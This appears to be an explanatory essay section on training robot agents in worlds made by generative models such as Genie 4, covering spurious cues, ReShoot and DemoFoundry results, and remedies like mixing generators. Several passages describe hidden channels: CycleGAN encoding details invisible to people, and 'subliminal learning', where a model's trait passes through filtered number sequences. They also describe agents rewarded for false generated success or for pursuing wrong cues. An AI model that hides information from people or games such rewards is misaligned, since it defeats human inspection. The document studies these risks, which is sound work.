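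Random forces can prepare a robot for a dragging cable, or for the rubber glove and plush giraffe of OpenAI's informal tests, because these also push on the robot or change how it moves. But random forces don't affect the tint, so a robot that stumbles on its way to the tinted door still collects its reward there. Likewise, CoinRun's designers could push the character at random in every level, and the coin would still be at the right-hand end.

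## Randomizing worlds produced by a generative model

CoinRun's designers could have moved the coin by changing a few lines of code. A generated world has no code that sets the coin's position, because a learned model produces each frame from a text prompt, a random seed, the user's actions so far and perhaps a reference image. Designers can prompt the model to put the coin somewhere else, but they can't be sure that everything else will stay the same.

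### Setting a parameter and prompting for a change

In the graphical simulators that Liu and David describe, a wall's colour is a named property of a material. A world from such a simulator can be written as

world = R(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where R is the rendering program and each e is a setting. If e₁ is the wall's colour, designers can draw a new e₁ and keep e₂ to eₙ. Only the wall changes, along with anything the program computes from it, such as reddish light on the floor. For a generated world, the formula is

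world = G(prompt, reference image, seed, actions)

and the wall's colour is not among the inputs. The generator has learned from images and videos which features tend to occur together. If most red walls in its training data belonged to restaurants, a prompt for a red wall may also produce dim light and wooden tables. Keeping the same seed doesn't prevent this, because the new prompt changes what the model does with the random numbers.

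A simulator can intervene on a wall alone, showing what a particular room would look like if that wall were painted red. A generator instead produces a typical room with a red wall, whose other features may also differ.

The side effects are sometimes harmless. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the prompt asks for a red or a white wall, regardless of which door is correct. The dim light and the tables that come with red walls are then also unrelated to which door is correct, and the agent sees some extra variety. But if rooms with red walls also have narrower doors, a robot may need to move differently, so the change is no longer incidental.

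A feature that the generator links to the goal is a more serious problem. Suppose the agent has to reach an exit, and exits in the generator's training videos were usually better lit than other doors. Even if the designers prompted for a thousand wall colours, the brighter door would still usually be the exit.

New seeds redraw everything the prompt leaves open, including features nobody has listed. This is an advantage over a hand-built simulator, where unlisted features usually stay as the designers made them. But the new draws follow the patterns the generator has learned. If it puts a faint orange tint in front of the correct door in 93% of rooms, a million seeds will produce about 930,000 such rooms. Designers could prompt for rooms with the tint at the wrong door, but only if they had noticed the pattern.

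### What users of Genie 4 can control

On 27 October 2026, Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, which has sound, more advanced physics and steering by the company's Gemini models. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how users can write an initial prompt, steer the camera with ordinary controls and type changes to a running scene, such as a new object or different weather.

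According to Popular AI, Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift during long sessions, navigation or complex edits, and lists complex interactions and spatial accuracy as open problems. Viewers of the launch videos noticed a castle tower that changed from square to round, and a motorcyclist who gained a helmet although Google's published prompt specified a rider without one. These informal observations show that unrequested changes happen, but they don't measure how often.

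Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* gives some limits for the previous version, Genie 3. Its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and the model retains specific changes for up to a minute. An agent trained on longer tasks in such worlds might learn not to return to objects it left behind. This habit would be sensible in training but harmful in a real kitchen, and varying the wall colours or weather would not discourage it.

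The published examples so far mostly concern testing. Google DeepMind (2025) placed SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in virtual worlds, in newly generated Genie 3 worlds and reports that the agent oriented itself, understood instructions and took sensible actions towards its goals. Google says in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* that training and testing agents in more lifelike worlds "brings us closer to their successful deployment in the physical world". The launch demonstrations don't show how well a robot trained in Genie 4 would perform outside it.

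### When the task description affects the outcome

In Google DeepMind's work with Genie 3, only the agent received a goal. The world model just predicted what would follow from the agent's actions. In one Genie 4 demonstration, by contrast, the language model Gemini 4 Argon divides a game of checkers into steps and sends new text to the world model while a simulated humanoid robot plays.

雷峰网's *拉爆游戏引擎？*, an October 2026 analysis on a Chinese technology news site, warns that the text may influence whether the robot appears to succeed. Suppose a robot arm has to put liquid into one small well of a laboratory plate, and it lines up the pipette correctly in one attempt but clearly misses in another. If the text describes a successful transfer, the generator may show success both times. A second model that judges the result from the images would then mark both attempts as successful, so training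 would not reward the agent for aiming correctly.

This failure is possible, but the argument for it does not rest on a measurement. Google DeepMind has not disclosed how Genie 4 combines the text with the earlier frames. 雷峰网 suggests starting repeatedly from the same scene, changing one action and checking whether the outcome changes as it should. For checkers, a separate program could also check whether the game follows the rules. But if that program reads the pieces' positions from faulty generated images, it may repeat their errors.

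*AnyGoal* (2026) offers experimental evidence that learned worlds can respond wrongly to actions. Researchers often train world models on recordings of experts, whose actions are strongly correlated with their situations. *AnyGoal* notes that a model trained on Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block, may therefore learn how expert attempts usually continue instead of what each action does. The model fails on a variant where the agent must avoid the block, even though this only requires familiar movements in two dimensions. Several kinds of world model fail on this benchmark, including ones that don't generate images.

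An agent trained inside such a model could learn that some careless actions work. Changing the scene's appearance would not correct this, because those actions would work whatever the scene looked like.

### Repainting recorded demonstrations

Some researchers use generative models only for appearance and take the movements from elsewhere. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi et al., 2026) starts with recordings of a robot doing a task. A vision-language model describes the scene and changes one attribute in the description, such as an object's colour. A video generator then redraws the whole recording to match the new description, guided by the outlines in the original frames. The robot's recorded actions stay the same, and the written instruction changes where necessary.

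They tested this on two robot arms. The first had to put a cube on a tray. It learned from 43 recordings with a red cube and a copy of each with the cube repainted blue. The second arm learned four placement tasks from 100 recordings with black objects and 700 repainted versions in other colours.

| Test | Recordings only | Recordings and repainted versions |
|---|---|---|
| First arm, red cube | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
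| First arm, blue cube next to a red one | 0 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Second arm, black objects | 21 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Second arm, recoloured objects | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

Repainting clearly helped with new colours. The fall from 14 to 10 successes with the red cube could be chance. But the researchers had chosen to vary colour, so these tests don't show what happens with a feature nobody thought of.

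The simulated benchmark LIBERO-Plus, which alters familiar tasks in seven ways, provides some evidence on that question. Kim and colleagues found that adding repainted recordings raised the success rate from 82.3% to 85.5%. The success rate rose most, by 22.5 percentage points, when the camera position changed, and it rose by 12.1 points under sensor noise, though the researchers had asked for neither kind of variation. It did not improve under changed lighting, even though the descriptions often changed words about light. Performance on reworded instructions fell.

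The unrequested benefits probably come from changes to the image that nobody asked for. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the repainted frames differed from the originals by an average of 81 in the main view and 47 in the view from the robot's wrist. The difference was at least as large in parts of the image that didn't contain the edited object, so a request for a red bowl changed much more than the bowl. However, 20.5% of the attempted edits didn't change the description, and those episodes still went into training.

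The outlines limit what can change. They keep the recorded actions roughly appropriate for the new images, although the edges of objects and of the gripper sometimes drift. They also preserve the layout, so if every recording showed a coin at the right-hand end, every repainted version would too.

Kim and colleagues compared their method with training on recordings alone, not with a randomized simulator. *CRAFT* (2026) compares training on its generated videos with a simpler alternative, standard colour changes to the images. On three real two-armed tasks under unfamiliar lighting, policies trained on the generated videos succeeded more often.

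### A comparison with simulator randomization

*DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) directly compares generated appearance with ordinary domain randomization. A language model builds a simulated copy of a real scene and writes a program to carry out the task. The simulator runs this program with objects in random positions and keeps the successful attempts. A video generator then turns the plain simulated footage into realistic video, while the robot's actions still come from the simulator.

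The researchers varied the scene's appearance by changing the text prompt. They trained one policy on the resulting videos and another on ordinary simulator images with randomized appearance. They then tested both policies on a real robot, which had to put an object on a tray in conditions that the training variations had covered. The first row of the table shows how policies trained without appearance randomization did on the same task when the conditions were unchanged.

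| Real-world condition | Simulator images | Generated video |
|---|---|---|
| Usual appearance, no randomization in training | 11 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Green bottle | 5 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| New background colour | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| New lighting | 2 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

The policy trained on generated video did much better in every row, but it was already 11 successes ahead when neither policy had trained with varied appearance. Much of its advantage may therefore come from realism rather than a better way of randomizing. A clearer test would train both policies on equally realistic images and vary the same features, through settings for one policy and prompts for the other.

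The generated videos matched the simulated movements fairly well. In a separate test, 95.23% of events, such as contact with an object, occurred within half a second of the right time. Wang and colleagues note that different camera views of the same scene can still disagree, and that errors can build up over time. The generator produces video in clips of 158 frames, or about 6.6 seconds, and starts each clip from the last frame of the previous one, so a mistake in that frame can carry over.

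Because the simulator still determines where objects are, designers can place them independently of everything else on their list. They can also check success from the simulator's record. When a system generates the whole world from a prompt, designers lose both advantages.

Changing only the training images also gives a robot no practice at new movements. *GreenWAM* (2026) reports that a robot policy's success rate fell by 12% with new background textures and by 8% when the table was up to 3 centimetres higher or lower. Replacing backgrounds in the training images raised success in randomized scenes by 13.1%. This method could not add demonstrations for a higher table, because the arm would have to move differently.

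### Patterns that people don't notice

Anyone who watched closely could see the drifting tower and the helmet, but generated data can also contain information that people would be unlikely to find by looking. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) described an early example in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. They studied two networks, one that turned aerial photographs into street maps and one that turned the maps back into photographs. Training penalized any difference between the original photograph and the final one.

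The second network restored details that should have been lost in the street map, such as dark spots on a roof. It could do this because the first network had encoded them in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern, almost invisible to people, which the second had learned to decode. This code developed without anyone designing it, because it reduced the penalty.

A video generator used for robot training has no such partner network, so it has no equivalent pressure to hide information, but it might still leave traces by accident. DemoFoundry's generator receives a whole clip of simulated movement before it draws the first frame, so an early frame could contain traces of what the arm does seconds later. A policy that learns to imitate the arm could use these traces in training, but real camera images would not contain them. Wang and colleagues don't report such an effect, and their policies'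 success on a real robot suggests that the policies did not rely mainly on such traces.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of hidden information in language models, which they call subliminal learning. In their paper of that name, they instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number in the required format, then trained a copy of the original model on what remained. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

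The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models. The paper also proves that if a teacher and a student start with the same weights and the teacher then changes slightly, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. The proof does not cover models with unrelated starting weights.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues later traced much of the effect to a few places in the text where models with different preferences would have written something different (*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, 2025). Excluding those places from training mostly removed the effect, and even rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

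A world generator and the agent trained in its worlds usually have different starting weights, so subliminal learning is unlikely to explain the agent's mistakes in those worlds. That explanation would be more plausible if a company built both from the same pretrained video model. In that case, removing visible references to a trait would not be enough to show that the data were free of it.

The map network hid details of a picture, and the language model passed on a preference through text, so neither finding shows an agent learning a wrong goal in a generated world. No one seems to have published an experiment that trained agents in generated worlds and then tested whether their goal had come to include a pattern from the generator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention generative environment models as one way to get a very wide range of training situations, but they used hand-built mazes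 in their own experiments.

A direct test could use a generator in which researchers deliberately link a faint feature to the goal. They would train agents with many prompts and seeds, then separate the feature from the goal and see which one the agents pursue. This would show whether ordinary variation in prompts and seeds is enough to break a known link, though finding links that nobody planted would be harder.

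### More prompts and more generators

Writing more prompts is the simplest remedy, and it works for any feature that someone can describe and the generator can reliably change. A language model can write the prompts, but its output may also be skewed. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 88% of the model's edits concerned object colour, surface material or background, although it could choose among six kinds of change. Searching for levels with high regret could find prompts that expose the agent's failures, if the rewards in those worlds were reliable. Neither approach would remove a fault that appears whatever the prompt, such as failing to preserve objects that have been out of view for too long.

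Using several generators could remove a cue that nobody has described. Return to the two doors, with the lamp already randomized and the sign right in 90% of rooms. Generator A puts the orange tint at the correct door in 93% of its rooms, while generator B puts it at a random door. If half the rooms come from each, the tint is right in

0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 50% = 71.5%

of rooms. The best policy then follows the sign, and the designers have removed the tint as a useful cue without knowing about it. The second generator provides the kind of difference between environments that the formal diversity condition requires.

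This works only if the agent can't tell the generators apart. If A's images are slightly softer than B's, the agent can follow the tint in A's rooms and the sign in B's, which gives it a score of

0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 90% = 91.5%

That is better than the 90% it gets by always following the sign, so training would favour the mixed strategy. The agent's behaviour in a real building would then depend on which generator's images the building resembled. It would help to make the two styles harder to distinguish, and also to increase the share of rooms in which the tint was wrong.

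The generators also have to differ in the incidental patterns they learned. If both learned from videos in which exits were well lit, mixing their worlds would leave light as reliable a cue to the exit as before. Different architectures are not enough to prevent this. Wang and colleagues adapted two video models from different companies, but trained both on the same 1,884 pairs of real and simulated videos, so any peculiarity of those pairs could affect both. *AnyGoal* found that several types of world model fail in similar ways, which is another reason not to treat generators as independent just because they work differently. Training data from different places, recorded for different purposes, would be a better sign of independence.

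### Image transformations and tests in other worlds

Random image transformations need no second generator. Blurring, noise and color changes should disrupt many faint patterns like those Chu and colleagues found, especially if the patterns depend on exact pixel values. Random convolution would disrupt more of them. But a brightly lit exit would usually still stand out, as the tinted floor did after filtering. Genie 4 also produces sound, which image transformations do not affect. If a hum accompanied the correct door, an agent that received the sound could follow it even if its view were completely scrambled.

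Transformations also can't fix a generated world that responds wrongly to actions. In the pipette example, if the world showed a success that the agent's actions shouldn't have produced, the agent would still be rewarded even if the image were blurred.

Designers can instead reserve one source of worlds for testing. An agent that followed the orange tint would score 93% in generator A's rooms but about 50% in a hand-built simulator without that link. The designers could tell from this drop that something was wrong, even if they had never noticed the tint. If the test worlds came from another generator with the same link, the agent would score 93% again and pass.

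An agent might score low because it follows the wrong cue or because it fails to recognize doors in an unfamiliar style. To tell which, testers would have to look at where it went, as Langosco and colleagues did when their agents ran past the coin.

Physical tests avoid flaws that all generators share, and both Kim and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested their policies on real robots. But a test in one laboratory can miss a cue that is also reliable there. If the brightest door in the laboratory is also its exit, a robot that heads for bright doors will pass the test. Once designers use results on one set of test worlds to choose prompts or training methods, they need a new set, because the chosen agent may have succeeded through a cue that works only in the old one.
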